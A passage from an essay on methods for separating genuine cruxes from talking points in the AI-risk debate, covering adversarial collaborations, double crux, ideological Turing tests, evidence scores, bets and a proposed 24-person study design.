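For Narayanan and Kapoor, the test is closer to a peripheral prediction. In their 2025 guide they wrote that recursive self-improvement "is not a crux for us", because the obstacles to superintelligence lie outside the AI system. A year later, Narayanan based his argument on grounds other than the failures his own group had documented. He predicts that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs would bring no sudden break. He could have kept that prediction even if an agent's paper had earned a 6.

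But "not a crux" is too strong. In a passage that the joint article quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Recursive self-improvement would therefore change their view to some extent. A successful shadow evaluation would be at most an early sign of such self-improvement.

The researchers collected predictions in advance. Twelve collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that an agent would earn at least a weak acceptance, and the highest estimate was 95%. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, which didn't happen. These predictions show who was surprised by the result, but none of the survey's published questions asked how a success or a failure would change anyone's view of self-improvement. The researchers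 therefore had no agreed way to interpret the scores when they came in.

The joint article has the same gap. A reader asked in the comments what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The reader also asked the *AI 2027* authors whether AI would remain a normal technology if it did 60–70% of AI research tasks but people still had to supply the creative ideas. The shadow evaluations later found something close to this. Their results would have been much more informative if each side had answered in 2025.

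Both sides have published other predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* website has a page for bets and bounties, and its authors planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios. The joint article doesn't mention a bet between the two sides.

A bet would be easier to arrange now than in July 2025, when workshop participants couldn't find a strong disagreement about the next few years. Since November 2026 the two sides have strongly disagreed about whether AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2029. They would first have to agree on who decides whether a system qualifies, and on whether it must perform that well outside the laboratory. Kirgis and colleagues have invited adversarial collaboration on their next studies, so the *AI 2027* authors could help choose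 the papers and the graders, and both sides could write down beforehand what each score would mean.

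## How to tell a crux from a talking point

To find out whether a reason matters to someone, researchers have to ask what that person would think if the reason turned out to be false. Only some of the projects described so far did anything like this. The projects also differed in who took part and in what happened to people who disagreed.

| Case | Who chose the participants | Anonymous? | How dissent appears | Who left | What changed |
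|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH mammography panel, 1997 | A planning committee | No | Minority report by two members | One of 13, whom the official record omits | The wording, but not the majority's conclusion |
| Delphi study of AI risks, 2025 | The researchers, through referrals and volunteers | Yes | Averages with intervals, and comments | 58 of 272 | Not reported |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Governments, for the advisory panel | No | "Some" and "others", without numbers | Not reported | Not measured |
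| Linda experiments, 2001 | The rivals themselves | No | Separate discussion by each rival | Nobody | Each conceded a point, but they still disagreed |
| Consciousness theories, 2018–2025 | A foundation and a supporter of one theory | No | Registered predictions for each theory | A third family of theories, before the test | Neither camp gave up its theory |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | The organizers | Only at first | Medians for each group | 41 of 80 experts, 17 of 89 superforecasters | Almost nothing |
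| AI risk collaboration, 2023 | The organizers, with names from the funder | Aliases | Every person's forecasts | No reported departures | Concerned median fell from 25% to 20%; skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12% |
| *AI 2027* joint statement, 2025 | The authors themselves | No | Remarks such as "only barely" | Nobody | They published 11 agreed points |

None of these projects converted one side to the other's view, so a better measure of success is whether people learned something new about the dispute. The adversarial collaborations did best by that measure. They revealed the effect of extra categories in the Linda experiments, the missing response in the prefrontal cortex, and how little several popular topics in the AI debate would change anyone's forecast.

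In all three projects, people who disagreed took part themselves, and the published record kept their predictions separate. The NIH panel's statement and the *International AI Safety Report* each had to have one main text, which made it harder to see who disagreed and by how much.

Anonymity shows no clear pattern, since psychologists working under their own names learned as much as forecasters using aliases. It may still matter more for AI risk, because nobody can now test predictions about 2100 by experiment, as psychologists can test even a famous colleague's claims. People discussing that future have little to go on except one another's reactions. Because the eight cases also differ in subject, size and length, they suggest which features are worth copying but can't show which ones produced the good results.

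### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique called double crux. A double crux is a statement that two people disagree about and that could change either person's mind about their larger disagreement. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, uses school uniforms as an example. If two people agree that schools should have uniforms only if uniforms prevent bullying, they can stop arguing about the policy and look for evidence on whether uniforms have that effect.

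The procedure has five steps:

1. The two people find a disagreement, which may be only a difference in probability.
2. They define their terms and choose a specific case. Whether someone should be more outgoing is too vague, but whether they should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday is not.
3. Each person lists what would change their own mind, and they compare the lists.
4. They imagine learning the answer to a shared item and check whether they would really change their minds.
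5. If they find a deeper disagreement underneath, they start again.

The fourth step is the most useful for exposing talking points. Sabien observes that people trying to win have a reason to hide their crux, perhaps among ten other supporting points, so that opponents waste time on those. But people can also be wrong about their own cruxes. Sabien allows that a pair may settle the shared question and then discover that one of them hasn't changed their mind.

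According to Sabien, the technique "has yet to receive formal study". The 2023 project gives some reason to doubt that it would work well on AI risk, because the two groups' five most valuable questions had nothing in common except trust in their own peers. Most considered opinions depend on many things, and it would be a coincidence if the same one were decisive for both people. Organizers can avoid this problem by asking each person for their own cruxes without insisting that they match.

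The method can also keep people talking when they should be reading. One reader of the handbook described a discussion among people who knew no medicine about whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They searched their own beliefs for something testable instead of opening a book on surgery.

### The ideological Turing test

In an ideological Turing test, a person tries to pass for an ideological opponent, much as a computer tries to pass for a human in Alan Turing's original test. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it on Econlib (2011) after his fellow economist Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan suggested putting Krugman in a chat room with five libertarian social scientists. Libertarian readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Caplan would face the same test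 among liberals.

The judges must not know who is pretending. A libertarian blogger who imitated liberal arguments reported in *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) that most readers were unconvinced, partly because they already knew the blogger's real views.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) ran a controlled version of the test in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They asked 600 people for three reasons on each side of a British dispute about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. A reason written by an opponent of a position passed if people who held that position agreed with it about as much as with their own side's average reason. About 54% of these imitations passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

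People who said they often read about the topic, or often argued with opponents, were no more likely to pass, which is discouraging for organizers who plan to assign more reading. The link between passing and respect for opponents was uncertain, because it depended on the pass mark. With the pass mark described above, 58% of those who passed on veganism and 56% of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral. With a different pass mark, the figures were 70% and 44%.

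Americans can also pass as members of the other party, at least in writing. In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 people wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party, and half were lying. Another 746 people tried to spot the fakes and did no better than chance, even with statements supporting their own party. A statistical program was right about 70% of the time, so the fakes differed from the real statements. But readers couldn't ask questions, as they could in Caplan's chat room, and a short statement of familiar opinions is easy to fake. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) tried live debates as well as writing with 203 people, though their aim was to reduce hostility.

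A more basic weakness of the test for finding cruxes is that someone who repeats an opponent's talking points will sound exactly like the opponent. The skeptics in the 2023 project could list the concerned side's arguments, but they left out that survival requires many things to go right. A harder test would ask people to predict how their opponents' forecasts would change after particular events. Organizers could score these predictions immediately, as in reciprocal scoring, and someone who knew only the talking points would probably do badly.

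### Sorting premises

Koçak and colleagues published their method of sorting premises in December 2025, applying it to interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. Their September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes. Two AI models independently extract each speaker's conclusions and premises, and a third reconciles the results. The models then compare optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, even when the speakers have never met.

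The models look for "root" disagreements, which, if resolved, would also remove others. On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. On jobs, forecasts were the largest group, at 48%. The models also check whether the two conclusions in each pair conflict. The conclusions conflicted in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, but only 26% on AI and human relationships, where optimists and pessimists were often talking about different things.

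In one comparison, Koçak and colleagues examined the views of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. The main source of their disagreement was whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four other disagreements depended on it.

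That root is a good candidate for a crux, but neither man has confirmed it. The judgments about which disagreements would disappear came from AI models, based only on what the speakers chose to say to a podcast audience. Two people checked the extracted arguments for 30 speakers, but this tests only whether the models extracted what was said accurately. The method is best used before a meeting, to produce a list of possible roots that the participants can correct.

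### Evidence for and evidence against

A single probability can hide how much someone thinks they know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a paper for the research center CSET, gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. From those three sides, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But you have firm evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, and up to four could have one. Lohn calls the one in six "belief" and the four in six "plausibility", and the gap between them measures ignorance.

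Lohn proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers add up to at most 1, and the remainder represents ignorance. An analyst can calculate a probability by dividing the first answer by the sum of the two.

Two people with very different probabilities could then turn out to agree about part of the case:

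| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

These numbers are Lohn's illustration, and nobody knows whether real participants would give similar ones. If they did, more debate about the reasons for concern would waste time, because the two people already agree on how strong those reasons are and disagree about how much is known about the reasons against concern.

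The scores could also predict who will change their mind. Suppose both people learn something that moves 0.01 from ignorance to evidence against catastrophe. By the same formula, the concerned person's probability falls from 25% to about 4%, while the skeptic's barely changes. If the concerned person says this evidence would make no difference, either the scores or the stated probability must be wrong.

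This sensitivity is also a weakness, because when ignorance is high the probability is a ratio of two tiny numbers that few people could estimate reliably. Raising the concerned person's first score from 0.0005 to 0.0015 would double the probability to 50%. Lohn acknowledges that experts may be no better at scoring evidence than at giving probabilities, and that different rules for combining experts' scores give different and sometimes paradoxical results. Organizers can avoid having to choose a rule by publishing each person's scores separately.

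### Bets

A bet makes it costly to exaggerate. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be doing AI research without human direction by the end of 2030, and Bob thinks the chance is 10%. They could bet at odds that match a 30% chance, with Alice putting up $30 and Bob $70. By their own estimates, each would gain $20 on average. If either refuses, the stated probability may have been exaggerated, although people also refuse bets because they dislike gambling or don't trust the other person to pay.

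A bet on extinction fails because the person who bets on it can't collect if they win. The usual way around this is for the skeptic to pay now and for the worried person to repay a larger sum later if humanity is still here. But this is a loan, and ordinary reasons for borrowing will outweigh the disagreement. A 20% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.3% a year, so someone who believes in it should accept only about 0.3 percentage points more interest than someone who thinks the risk is zero. Someone who needs a new roof might accept a larger difference than that. The two parties are also unlikely to be alive in 2100.

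Bets therefore have to be about nearer events, and they test only whether people believe their forecasts of those events. Alice could bet her savings that AI research will be automated and still think this has little to do with catastrophe. To find out whether she thinks the two are connected, somebody has to ask her how likely catastrophe is if AI research is automated, and how likely it is if it isn't.

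### Private and public answers

Organizers can ask the same question in private and in public and compare the answers. A person who says 20% on stage and 5% on an anonymous form is probably under some pressure from the audience, an employer or friends. This comparison is the most direct check for false consensus. The case of the transportation planners gives it some support, since they lowered their ratings to match a false group average and then mostly returned to their original ratings.

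A private answer is better evidence of what someone believes than a public one, but it can still mislead. People who remember their public answer may repeat it in private to feel consistent, so the private question should come first. They may also doubt that the form is anonymous, especially in a group of a dozen colleagues who know one another's opinions. And people sometimes use an anonymous survey to express dislike, so a harsh answer about opponents may reflect only that dislike.

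Comparing private and public answers also works better for forecasts than for reasons, because someone can sincerely give the same reason in both settings and be wrong about its importance.

### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and tells everyone that automated AI research is her crux. Bob puts the chance at 2% and has never said much about automated research. A moderator asks both of them how likely AI research is to be automated, and what chance of catastrophe they would give if it were and if it weren't.

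| | Alice | Bob | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present forecast of catastrophe | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Chance that AI research becomes automated by 2030 | 50% | 10% | |
| Forecast if it does | 21% | 11% | 10 points |
| Forecast if it does not | 19% | 1% | 18 points |

For Alice, automated research is a talking point. She expects to learn the answer within four years, and neither answer would change her estimate by more than a point. For Bob it is a crux, since a "yes" would make him more than five times as worried. On the value-of-information measure from the 2023 project, the question scores 0.06% of the maximum for Alice and 13% for Bob.

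Alice may be sincere. She may have noticed that the subject makes skeptics uneasy and gradually come to think of it as her own main reason. She should keep raising it with Bob, because it is the right argument for him. But if Bob spends a month collecting evidence that humans will continue to run AI research, he will only lower her estimate from 20% to 19%.

As in 2023, the expected convergence depends on whose probabilities the moderator uses. With Alice's even odds, the expected gap afterwards is half of 10 plus half of 18, or 14 points, which is four points narrower than before. With Bob's odds, it is a tenth of 10 plus nine-tenths of 18, or 17.2 points, which is less than one point narrower.

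Alice expects Bob's estimate to rise to an average of 6%, and Bob expects Alice's to fall to 19.2%. Publishing both calculations is more honest than choosing one, and it shows each of them that the other expects to be proved right.

The moderator should next ask Alice what would bring her down to 10%. She might say she needs proof that companies can switch off a system that resists, whether or not that system does research. That could be her real crux, so the moderator should also ask for two conditional forecasts about it. Either way, Alice should review her numbers, because in 2023 some participants reversed the direction of their ten-minute answers after thinking for an hour.

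### When no single reason is a crux

The main objection to this method is that a person may have several reasons for a view, each sufficient on its own. Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun reached his conclusion about catastrophic risks by three parallel lines of reasoning. If someone refuted one, he could sensibly keep his view because of the other two. A low score for each reason would not show that he was insincere or that the reasons were unimportant.

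Suppose Carol thinks that AI will improve gradually, that defenses will keep up, and that people will be able to shut down dangerous systems. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% if at least one of these is true and at 20% if all three are false. She gives each a 10% chance of being false and treats them as independent.

| What Carol has learned | Her forecast of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.02% |
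| One of her reasons is false | 1.19% |
| Two are false | 2.9% |
| All three are false | 20% |

If a moderator asked Carol only about one reason at a time, each would seem to be a talking point, and the moderator would wrongly conclude that no evidence could change her mind. But she would give the same forecast as Alice if asked about all three reasons together.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. Only 6% of the conclusions in the podcast study drew on more than one line of argument. The true share is probably higher, because interviewers seldom ask for a second argument when the first sounds complete.

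To fix this, organizers should ask participants how likely each combination of events is instead of multiplying the separate probabilities, because the events are often related. A sudden jump in AI's abilities could make all three of Carol's reasons fail at once. If she thought that one reason failing made it 50% likely that the other two had failed too, her forecast after a single failure would be 10.5%, and each reason would be a crux after all.

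Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own project in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. They presume their questions were related, since AI is more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI in a world where evaluators find power-seeking AI, but they don't know how strong the relationship is.

Ten questions have 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, which is too many to ask about. Each participant could instead choose the three events that matter most to them and give a forecast conditional on each of the eight combinations of "yes" and "no". The eight forecasts, weighted by how likely the participant thinks each combination is, should average to their present forecast, which helps catch careless answers.

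A crux can also be easy to miss when someone is nearly certain of the answer, as happened with the "red flags" of 2023. If Alice were 99% sure that AI research would become automated, the question would have a tiny expected value for her, even if a "no" would lower her forecast from 20% to 5%. Before calling something a talking point, the moderator has to check the forecast given the unlikely answer as well as the average.

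### Rules that protect dissent

These questions are worth little if the people with the most unusual answers never join, or leave halfway through. Five rules would help.

Each side should nominate its own members, instead of leaving the choice to the organizers and a funder as in 2023, so that neither can complain later that it had weak representatives. A side might send only loyalists, so its opponents should be able to reject a few names. Finding skeptics may be the hardest part. One commenter on *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* predicted that most skeptics wouldn't care enough to take part, which is a good reason to pay participants properly.

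Someone outside the project should interview everyone who leaves, because an organizer who sees only unanswered emails can't tell whether people left because they were busy or because they felt outnumbered. Another comment on the same proposal describes a 2019 contest for adversarial collaborations in which many teams dropped out and coordination took a lot of work.

If participants leave, their last answers should still be counted, to prevent the kind of false consensus that departures can create in a Delphi panel. Those answers may become outdated, particularly in a project that lasts for years, so the report should give the results with and without them.

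Any participant should be able to publish a minority report, including someone who has resigned, as Jeanne Petrek did from the NIH panel. A length limit would keep one unhappy member from taking up too much of the report. Minority reports should be due after the main text, so that dissenters can respond to what the majority wrote.

Finally, organizers should publish how many people on each side endorsed each sentence. If 18 of 24 people endorse a sentence, the headline figure is 75% whether they are nine from each side or all 12 skeptics and half of the concerned group.

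### A design for a dispute over AI

The design below combines these devices for two related questions. The first is whether AI will carry out AI research without human direction by the end of 2030, and the second is whether AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years at some point before 2100. It needs 24 participants in four groups of six:

| | Expects automated AI research by 2030 | Does not expect it |
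|---|---|---|
| Puts catastrophe at 10% or more | 6 people | 6 people |
| Puts catastrophe at 2% or less | 6 people | 6 people |

The four groups separate skepticism about AI's capabilities from skepticism about its risks. Each side nominates 18 people, nine for each of its two groups, and the other side may reject up to three. The organizers draw the final 12 at random from the rest. An arbiter whom both sides accept keeps the records, with help from two moderators and an analyst.

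| When | What participants do | Hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | Give private forecasts, scores for the evidence on each side, and their three main reasons | 3 |
| Weeks 3–4 | Agree on definitions, correct a map of their premises, and take an ideological Turing test | 5 |
| Weeks 5–8 | Have four calls with opponents and write down possible cruxes | 10 |
| Weeks 9–10 | Give conditional forecasts on eight questions, then on combinations of their own top three | 9 |
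| Weeks 11–12 | Give final answers in private and then in public, and write any minority reports | 5 |
| Every six months for three years | Update their forecasts and explain any change | 12 in total |

The first 12 weeks take each participant 32 hours, about as long as the median concerned participant spent in 2023. Follow-up surveys bring the total to 44 hours per person, or 1,056 hours in total. Paying participants $100 an hour would cost $105,600, before staff costs. Participants also risk some embarrassment, because their final public answers carry their names. They should know this before they join, and the arbiter should never publish anyone's private answers next to their public ones. The report would include only the number of people whose private and public answers differed by more than a factor of two.

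Language models could draft the maps of premises, much as they organized the competing claims for Mellers and colleagues. Each participant would then correct their own map. In the ideological Turing test, participants would write as an opponent, answer follow-up questions, and predict the other side's median conditional forecasts.

The organizers would fix two definitions before anyone sees the results. A question counts as a crux for a person if it has at least 2% of the maximum value of information, alone or combined with other questions. It counts as a talking point if the person listed it among their three main reasons in the first two weeks, but neither answer would move their forecast by more than a tenth, alone or in any combination with answers to other questions. Many questions will be neither, and the report should leave them unlabeled.

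To count as agreed, a statement would need private support from at least nine of the 12 people on each side, counting the last answers of anyone who had left. Each side would also have to name an event that would contradict the statement. A prediction that no AI system will complete a research project without human direction before 2029 could meet this second requirement, but "AI poses serious risks" would not.

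The follow-up surveys would test whether people can predict their own changes of mind. If Bob said his forecast would move to 11% if AI research became automated, and it did, his next forecast should be near 11%. A different figure wouldn't prove that he had mispredicted his reaction, because other news will have arrived in the meantime. But if most participants barely changed their forecasts after events they had called decisive, organizers would have to stop trusting conditional forecasts to identify cruxes.

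Several parts of this design have been tried before. The 2023 participants made conditional forecasts and held long calls with opponents, and Brand and colleagues showed that large groups of strangers can take an ideological Turing test. Nobody seems to have tested that exercise on AI forecasters, or Lohn's evidence scores on anyone in this dispute. The rules for rejecting nominees and interviewing people who leave are guesses about what would work, and the cutoffs of 2%, a tenth and nine out of 12 are arbitrary. It may be hard to find six people who are very worried about AI but expect slow progress.

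The combinations are the riskiest part because each participant would have to give eight probabilities and eight forecasts that are consistent with one another. A pilot with eight people would cost about $26,000 for the first 12 weeks. If the participants can't give consistent answers, the organizers should ask only what each person would think if all three events went against their expectations.
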